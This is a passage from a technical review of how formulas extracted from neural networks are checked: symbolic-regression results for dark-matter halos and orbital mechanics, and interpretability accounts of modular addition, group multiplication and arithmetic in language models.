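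The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hand-designed formula, which has three constants and adds up the masses within exactly 20 units. In the new formula, C₇ is 20.3, which makes a neighbour's weight almost a step function of distance. The weight is 99% of its maximum at 80% of the distance where it falls to half, and only 2% at 120%. The new formula therefore has a cut-off too, but the fit set its position and sharpness. This cut-off probably reflects the smoothing that defined the target, not a property of dark matter. Giving the hand-designed formula an adjustable cut-off would show how much of the improvement comes from fitting the cut-off.

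The two formulas also disagree about the effect of the halo's own mass. If Mᵢ goes from 1 to 10 (in the units of the fit) and the surroundings stay the same, the term containing Mᵢ rises by about 15% in the hand-designed formula and falls by about 16% in the new one. Comparing halos with similar surroundings but different masses would be a good way to test them against each other. Cranmer and colleagues say that the new formula makes physical sense, but they leave some of its differences from the hand-designed one for later work.

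Their best check was a test outside the sampled range. They removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1, trained a new network on the rest, and repeated the search, which returned a formula of the same form.

| | Error on the remaining 80% | Error on the removed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula's error rises by only 10% on the removed halos, while the network's more than doubles. This is good evidence, at least within this simulation, that the formula summarizes the data and isn't just an approximation that holds over a limited range. But it also counts against the formula as a description of what the network computes, because a formula that described the network exactly would have made the same errors on those halos.

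Cranmer and colleagues also searched without the masses and found a similar formula that uses the relative speed of two halos instead. They suggest that speed stands in for mass, since heavier halos accelerate matter more. This explanation is plausible, but the formula's error is 0.120, about the same as that of the hand-designed formula.

The 2020 paper reports no null run and no test on a second simulation, so it isn't clear whether the constants in its formula would hold in a universe with a different amount of matter. *A universal equation to predict Ωₘ from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) applies a similar method to halo catalogues and also tests the result on galaxies. It predicts Ωₘ, a measure of how much matter the universe contains, so it tests the general approach but not the 2020 formula.

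### Newton's law from solar-system orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, moved from simulated particles to the solar system. They took the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013, then trained a graph network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for validation. The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates them from orbits fitted to observations using known gravitational physics. The data are therefore realistic but in a sense already contained the law of gravity.

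The network also had a lot of physics built in:

- Its inputs are the separations between bodies, so the force can't depend on where the solar system is.
- The force of one body on another is equal and opposite to the force in return (Newton's third law).
- The forces on a body add up, and dividing the sum by one trainable number for that body gives its acceleration (Newton's second law). That number plays the role of mass.
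- Random rotations of the training data discourage the network from preferring any direction.

Training still had to determine the masses and how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. These constraints also remove most of the freedom in the coordinates. In the earlier tests on simulated particles, the recovered messages could be mixtures of the force components and could leave out the receiving particle's mass. Here the network must output the force itself, because the same value has to give the right acceleration for both bodies.

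Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 points that they hadn't used in training. The inputs were the learned masses, the separation and the distance, and the target was the network's force. The search tried over 100 million formulas. By the earlier estimate, the best of that many useless formulas would reach an R² of only about 0.07 on 500 independent points, so chance is not a serious worry.

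They picked out the six formulas with the highest PySR scores, plus a more complex one for comparison. The top score went to

F = −G × M₁ × M₂ × **r** / r³

where **r** is the separation as a vector and r is its length. This is Newton's law. Since PySR's score is not a reliable guide by itself, they also used the candidates to predict the orbits over the three validation years, and Newton's law had the lowest error there too. This second check matters because the search minimised squared error, which gives the largest forces the most weight. The pull between the Sun and Jupiter is about 12 times that between the Sun and the Earth, so the same percentage error counts about 140 times as much. The orbit test measures errors relative to each body's own acceleration.

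The orbit test had few plausible alternatives to rule out. Only two of the formulas with plotted orbits contain the masses. The search also allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it couldn't have returned a force proportional to 1/r^2.1 rather than 1/r^2. Refitting the law with a free exponent would show how tightly the data constrain the exponent.

The masses provide another check, because the network was not given them. The masses it learned were off by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network's force function with the formula and trained the masses again, which reduced the average error to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly pull on anything else, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. This is expected, because a body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration and affects only the motion of its neighbours.

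As with the halos, the formula did better than the network it came from. The network's orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months, while the formula with refitted masses did as well as Newton's law with the correct masses. Because the researchers refitted the masses after replacing the network's force function with the formula, the replacement tested whether the formula is a good law for the solar system, not whether it describes the network's mechanism.

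Lemos and colleagues acknowledge how much prior knowledge the method needed, and they recommend treating the formulas as candidates for further experiments. They are less cautious in claiming that the formula can model galaxies while the network can't. Their data don't test this claim, and proponents of modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND) dispute Newton's law for galaxies.

### Five force laws from one transformer

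A general-purpose network has none of these constraints. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It reads each planet's coordinates as tokens and predicts the next ones with an R² above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that predicting no movement would already give an R² of about 0.998, based on the paper's error figures. The transformer's squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's, so it clearly predicts orbits well.

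The network was fine-tuned to predict force. PySR then searched its predictions for a formula giving the strength of the force between a planet and its star in terms of the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the true distance r. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of 1,000 predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
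| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The control experiment replaced the transformer with an "oracle" that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The oracle predicted each force by averaging the forces of the two most similar training examples. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

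Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The alternative explanation is that no short formula describes the transformer's predictions, so the search fitted chance features of each sample.

The details in the appendix favour the alternative explanation. All five samples are random draws from the same set of test predictions, made by a single fine-tuned transformer. Because the transformer was the same for every sample, the differences between the formulas must come from the sampling and the search. The transformer may well use different rules of thumb for different orbits, but every sample contains a similar mixture of those rules.

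The formulas also can't all describe the same function well. The second depends only on m₁ and the fifth only on m₂. The simulation draws the two masses independently, so these two formulas can agree only if both are nearly constant. One of them is nearly constant, whichever symbol stands for the planet. Planets in the simulation have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and masses that small change the value of either formula by less than 0.1%.

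The fourth formula has other signs of a poor fit. Adding 8569.2 inside a sine is the same as adding 5.2, so the constant's size is meaningless. Between the smallest and largest typical distances in the simulation, the sine changes sign about 13 times, although the strength of a force can't be negative. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance.

The paper doesn't give the formulas' fit errors, which would do much to show whether they are spurious. The search allowed trees of up to 20 nodes built from three inputs, constants and six operators, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ trees. By the earlier estimate, the best spurious formula among them would have an R² of about 0.08 on 1,000 well-behaved points. If the five formulas fit no better than that, they carry no information about the transformer.

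Given the ranges of mass and distance in the simulation, the largest forces at these points are about two billion times the smallest. Most are close to zero compared with the few strongest, which dominated the loss because PySR minimised the absolute error. Vafa and colleagues kept the formula with the best score from three restarts. When no formula fits well, the best score can come from a very small improvement, which may differ from sample to sample. They don't report whether the three restarts on one sample agreed, a comparison that would have separated the effect of the seed from that of the sample.

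The oracle shows that these settings can recover Newton's law from nearly exact forces, but not how much error the search can tolerate. A better control would add errors to the true forces until they were as inaccurate as the transformer's predictions, then run the same search. If PySR still returned Newton's law, its failure on the transformer would be much stronger evidence that the transformer hadn't learned the law.

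The oracle also has an advantage unrelated to the laws of physics, because it is given the planet's mass, which varies by a factor of 10,000 and has a large effect on the force. The transformer is given only the orbits, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on those because the simulation leaves out the pull of planets on each other. Lemos and colleagues had the same problem with Mercury and Venus. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for it by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so a network that had learned the law could have worked out the rest of the orbit from those.

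Two of their other experiments at least partly avoid this problem. In one, they trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The search returned m₁/exp(r), which falls with distance but is still not Newton's law. In the other, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which makes the masses irrelevant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the points from our solar system, the transformer still predicted the remaining forces poorly.

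The transformer failed to predict forces in a Newtonian way, and the paper's main test supports this without any formula search. When fine-tuned on 100 small artificial data sets, the transformer often treated very different orbits alike and similar ones differently. The five formulas add little to that evidence, and they shouldn't be read as laws that the transformer uses.

### Looking for force with probes

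Liu and colleagues blame the failure on how the transformer was set up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the network had to learn during training which positions were close together. This network's embeddings had given the linear probe an R² of 0.86, but when Liu and colleagues used the probe to redraw a circular orbit, it came out as four blurred clusters. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances, let alone forces.

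That argument is slightly overstated. The same network predicts the next position almost perfectly, so its later layers must contain much more accurate information about location than a linear probe can recover from the embeddings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored nonlinearly.

To study the effect of the bins, they trained small networks on sine waves and fitted a formula for the probe's error:

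1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. The formula fits very well (its own R² is about 0.995), but they fitted it only for up to about 100,000 tokens and 1,024 bins. With the 20 billion tokens and 7,000 bins of the original transformer, it gives an error of about 10⁻⁷, whereas the measured error is 0.14. The comparison isn't strict, because the task and the network are different. But Liu and colleagues also found in their own larger runs that the improvement slowed down, so the formula seems to be a range-limited approximation.

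The researchers then gave the transformer continuous coordinates instead of bins, added noise to the past positions during training so that it learned to handle its own errors, and shortened its context from 100 past positions to 2. Under Newton's laws, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one, as long as the time step is short.

| Quantity the probe looks for | R² with 100 positions | R² with 2 positions |
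|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Shape of the elliptical orbit | 0.998 | 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues interpret this as two ways of solving the task. The transformer fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues it when the context is long, as Kepler might have done, and computes the force when the context is short, as Newton would. The long-context version makes better predictions, so one couldn't tell from accuracy alone which method a network uses.

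The evidence for force comes only from linear probes, and Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation. They didn't search for a formula or change anything inside the network. They also don't report probing untrained networks for force. That baseline is important because the force depends only on the current position, which is one of the two inputs. A wide layer with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of that position, and a weighted sum of them might approximate the force.

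Accurate prediction may also be enough to produce a high score. For a short time step Δt,

force per unit mass ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

If a layer contains the predicted next position and both inputs, a linear probe can recover the components of the force by subtraction, even if the network never used the force to make its prediction. Comparing the two contexts is still informative, because a probe for force does worse on the network that predicts better. But the comparison doesn't show that the network computes the force before the position.

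An intervention could test this directly. The time step in these experiments is 0.2, so Δt² is 0.04. If the network works as Liu and colleagues suggest, changing the activations along the probe's direction to raise the encoded force by 1 should move the predicted position by about 0.04 in the direction of the force. For comparison, a researcher would also need to change the activations by the same amount in random directions.

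Even a successful intervention would not show how the force in Newton's law depends on mass, because every orbit in these experiments has the same central mass. It also remains unclear how to interpret the five formulas, because nobody in either study ran PySR on the forces from a short-context network. A natural next step would be to do so with new orbits that pass closer to the star than any in the training data.

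### The checks in each study

| Check | Halo formula | Solar-system law | Five force laws | Force probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data | Not stated for the main result | Three later years, also used to compare formulas | Test orbits, but no fit errors given | Not stated |
| Inputs outside the sampled range | Yes, denser halos | No | No | No |
| Repeated search | Same form on 80% of the halos | Ten training runs for the masses | Five samples, five formulas | No search |
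| Null run or untrained network | No | No | No | Not for force |
| Known answer | Only in earlier tests of the method | Newton's law and the masses | Newton's law, recovered from an oracle | True forces |
| Intervention | Replaced the network's functions, then refitted the constants | Replaced the force function, then retrained the masses | No | No |

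## How formulas from networks that do arithmetic were checked

Arithmetic has no units to check, but the researcher knows the right answer to every question and can sometimes test every possible input. For example, if a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112, there are only 12,769 pairs. A formula that fits all of them can't be an approximation that works only over part of the range. It can still describe a different computation from the one the network does, because different formulas can give the same answers.

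### Modular addition with five cosines

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum, as a clock does when 10 o'clock plus 5 hours makes 3 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the pairs. The network memorised those pairs first and got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. By studying its weights and activations, without an automated formula search, they concluded that the logit for each possible answer c is close to

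Σ αₖ × cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52

The embeddings supply the sines and cosines of wa and wb for each of these frequencies. Three identities do the rest:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

The attention and MLP layers compute the first two lines. The third is a weighted sum of their results, with cos(wc) and sin(wc) as fixed output weights. Every cosine reaches 1 at the right answer, but with a single frequency the best wrong answer would score 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

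Nanda and colleagues fitted the five coefficients αₖ to all 1.4 million logits, and the fit explained 95% of the variance. There are 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 possible frequencies, but even if each pair of inputs counted as only one observation, the best choice would explain less than 1% of the variance by chance. The formula also holds inside the network. The output weights project the MLP activations onto ten directions, and each projection matches the predicted sine or cosine of w(a + b) with an R² between 0.93 and 0.98.

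They then replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple polynomials in the sines and cosines of one frequency, which raised the loss by 3%. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. These relative changes matter little, because the original loss was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the ten directions is a much better test. It raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 that the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

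*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) repeats the test of directions on an image-generating network that learned to add pictures of numbers. The same identities fitted well there too.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks solve this task with a different formula. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the formula described above the "clock". They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both kinds can reach perfect accuracy and often place the numbers on circles.

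The clock has to multiply the two embeddings, which ordinary attention makes possible. With fixed attention, the network averages them instead. The midpoint between a and b on the circle is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, except that the sign may be reversed. ReLUs can compute absolute values, and |cos(t)| − |sin(t)| is close to cos(2t), so they can double the angle and remove the sign. This gives the pizza formula for the logit:

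|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and the logits are all zero. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

The two formulas differ most clearly in the logit of the right answer, which is the same for every pair under the clock formula but depends on a − b under the pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues therefore define distance irrelevance as the average standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same a − b, divided by their standard deviation over all pairs.

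| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the gradients for a and b | 0.99 | 0.33 |

The second row compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A formula that uses only the sum of the embeddings responds identically to both. Fixed attention passes on little besides that sum, so the architecture probably accounts for much of the 0.99. Distance irrelevance is better evidence for the pizza algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues treat it as decisive.

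They also kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embeddings and compared both formulas with the resulting logits. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, researchers might have taken the 75% as support for the clock. On logits that follow the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula with the best scale has an R² of 8/π², or about 0.81. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found is well above this, so it favours the clock for their network.

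Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues leave to future work to analyze in detail. Networks with partly fixed attention may also mix the clock and pizza algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes similar variety in earlier results, where one-layer MLPs used every available frequency and one-layer transformers used far fewer. A formula found in one network therefore needs to be checked again in any other, even one trained on the same task.

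How interpretable a network looks also depends on the choice of coordinates. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found networks that seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how researchers ordered the numbers. When the modulus is prime, the powers of a suitable number run through every nonzero remainder. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying two numbers then amounts to adding their exponents: 2 × 4 = 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶ = 1. Ordering the numbers by exponent instead of by size leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network is adding exponents.

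### Three accounts of group multiplication

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of these 120. Together they form the group S₅. The order matters, so for two rearrangements a and b, ab and ba can differ.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a formula for how networks combine two elements, a and b, of any finite group. It uses representations, which assign each element a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them using its ReLUs. It then gives each answer c a logit proportional to the trace of the matrix for abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations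 and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock formula.

Their main network for S₅ used two representations. In the first, the trace for abc⁻¹ is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. In the second, the trace is 1 if abc⁻¹ amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if it amounts to an odd number. A weighted sum of the two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the test loss fell by 70% when they replaced the logits with this sum. However, the account doesn't explain how the ReLUs multiply matrices.

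Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, gave a different account of the same kind of network. A smaller group divides a larger one into equal blocks called cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3 form a coset of S₅. The researchers found that a neuron's input weights are nearly constant within cosets, and argued that each neuron helps rule out one coset of answers. They supported this with ablations and interchange interventions.

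In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. All of them had both the pattern that Chughtai's group had reported in single neurons and the one that Stander's group had reported, so neither pattern could settle the dispute. The interventions didn't settle it either, because they gave results in the same direction when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where the coset account can't be right.

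They propose a more detailed account. In its simplest form for S₅, the network has a number t for each of the five places, and 25 kinds of neuron, one for each pair (i, j). If the network has to work out y followed by x, neuron (i, j) computes

ReLU(t at x⁻¹(i) − t at y(j))

Here y(j) is the place y moves object j to, and x⁻¹(i) is the place from which x moves an object to i. When the neuron is active, it lowers the logits of all answers that move j to i, relative to the others. If the right answer moves j to i, then y(j) and x⁻¹(i) are the same place, so the difference is zero and the neuron is inactive. No neuron therefore lowers the right answer's logit. Five neurons could lower a wrong answer's logit, and their differences add up to zero because the same five values of t are added and subtracted. If those values are all different, the differences can't all be zero, so at least one is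 positive and the wrong answer's logit ends up below the right answer's.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A program

1. builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly,
2. calculates by how much the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network,
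3. calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones, and
4. counts the input pairs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3.

The real network must be right on those pairs. A wrong explanation can make the guarantee too low but never too high. One could also run the network on all 14,400 pairs, so the explanation is useful only if it saves time. In Wu's account, symmetry makes every pair equivalent, so one run of the idealised network is enough.

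| Basis for the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Wu's account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Wu's account, the 55 networks without a known mismatch | 91.7% | – |

The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but they were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Among the latter, Wu and colleagues found 45 networks that didn't match their account. In some, the values of t differed from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs (i, j) were missing. If they had looked only at the fitted patterns in single neurons, they would have believed they understood all 100 networks.

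The 0% result is weaker evidence against the coset account because it also depends on how Wu and colleagues turned that account into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. They also prove that a set of input weights with both of the earlier patterns must have the form they describe. So Chughtai's and Stander's groups were each right about single neurons, but neither fully described how the neurons work together.

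The account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, a fact that wasn't used to build the account. The more common representation needs at least 25 neurons, compared with at least 100 for the rarer one.

Compact proofs would be hard to apply to a language model because nobody has an explanation of the whole network. For a small component with a finite list of inputs, a researcher could use the same steps to check a formula found by a search, but would bound the formula's error in predicting the activation instead of bounding accuracy.

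### How language models add

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) extends the clock to ordinary addition. In this account, a language model represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a line with circles. The line gives the number's size and each circle gives a remainder. For example, 27 and 37 are at the same angle on a circle with period 10. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert that helix into the answer's logits.

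Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to find which layers mattered most. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b matched the model's state at the last token better than a 27-dimensional principal component analysis. They consider the helix's causal effect and its presence in three models compelling evidence for the clock algorithm.

This is good evidence that the models represent a + b periodically, but weaker evidence for the clock. Principal component analysis isn't given a + b, so nine other functions of a + b, such as its powers, would be a harder comparison. The pizza also produces the sine and cosine of w(a + b), multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b, so finding the helix for a + b doesn't distinguish the pizza from the clock. A researcher could check whether the size of the helix's circles changes with a − b, as Zhong and colleagues did with logits.

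*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern and raises the logits of matching numbers. One neuron in layer 30 is labeled for results that match "005" and for results between 4 and 6. The three number tokens it raises most, 5, 005 and 05, fit these labels well, but the next three, 948, 891 and 349, fit neither. A null run with shuffled activations would show how often labels match this well by chance.

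Both accounts may be right. A neuron that is active only when the result ends in 5 repeats every ten numbers, so its activation is exactly a constant plus five cosines. The model could store a helix and have neurons that read simple patterns from it. To test this, a researcher could rotate the period-10 circle for one of the inputs by 36 degrees, a tenth of a turn, before the two numbers are combined. If the neurons depend on the helix, the answer's last digit should go up by one for almost every pair. If they respond to particular numbers in some other way, the digit should often stay the same.

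### Formulas fitted to a model's answers

Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, count the 1s in a six-digit binary string, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A script extracted the number from each reply, and PySR automatically searched for a formula linking the questions to the answers. The search used the model's outputs rather than its activations, so even a correct formula would describe which answers the model gives, not how it computes them.

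For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the accuracy-complexity front, but PySR's score favoured a longer one. For multiplication it chose

x₁ × (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 × sin(x₀)))

The chosen formula for addition contains the term 1/(sin(x₁) + 0.80). Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes some systematic errors. The search may instead have fitted a few unrelated mistakes. PySR's score depends on the ratio of losses, so when nearly every answer is right, a term that fits one or two large mistakes can greatly improve the score.

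The multiplication formula looks like a case of this. For about four-fifths of three-digit values of x₀, the extra term changes x₀ by less than 0.1. But for 132, 223, 842 and 933, sin(x₀) is almost exactly 1.66/31.3, so the term is at least 90 in size, however the printed constants were rounded. The formula's answer for 132 × 500 = 66,000 is therefore off by at least 45,000. If the sample contained any of these four numbers, the term may be a spike fitted to a few wrong answers. If not, the formula makes extreme predictions for inputs it was not fitted to. Running the model on a few products with 132 would be a quick test.

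A sine is also an odd way to describe errors in decimal arithmetic. Tan and colleagues allowed sin and exp to take only a single variable or constant, so the search could use sin(x₀) but not sin(0.63 × x₀), which repeats about every ten numbers. This left the search with no simple way to describe an error that depends on the last digit. With x₀ in radians, sin(x₀) changes almost at random from one whole number to the next, which makes it useful for picking out individual numbers.

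The other two formulas have more basic problems. As printed, the temperature formula gives about 32 for 30 degrees Celsius instead of 86, so a term is probably missing. The counting formula gives −4.8 for a string of six zeros and leaves out the last two digits. Tan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty with counting may be related to a theoretical result that transformers can't count exactly in inputs of arbitrary length. But there are only 64 strings of six binary digits, so that limit doesn't explain a failure here.

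The description of the experiment gives no sample size, held-out error or null run. To test whether the longer addition formula describes systematic errors or was fitted to individual mistakes, a researcher could keep both formulas unchanged, ask the model for a few thousand new sums, and compare how well the formulas predict its answers. The longer formula should predict the new wrong answers better than x₀ + x₁ does if the model's mistakes follow it, but no better, and probably worse, if the search fitted individual mistakes.

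A null run can test the same thing without new questions. The researcher subtracts the right answer from each of the model's answers, shuffles these errors among the questions, adds them back to the right answers and repeats the search. The shuffled data still follow x₀ + x₁ but contain no systematic errors. If the search again selects long formulas with sines and reciprocals, and they reduce the loss as much as before, the extra terms are not evidence of how the model adds.
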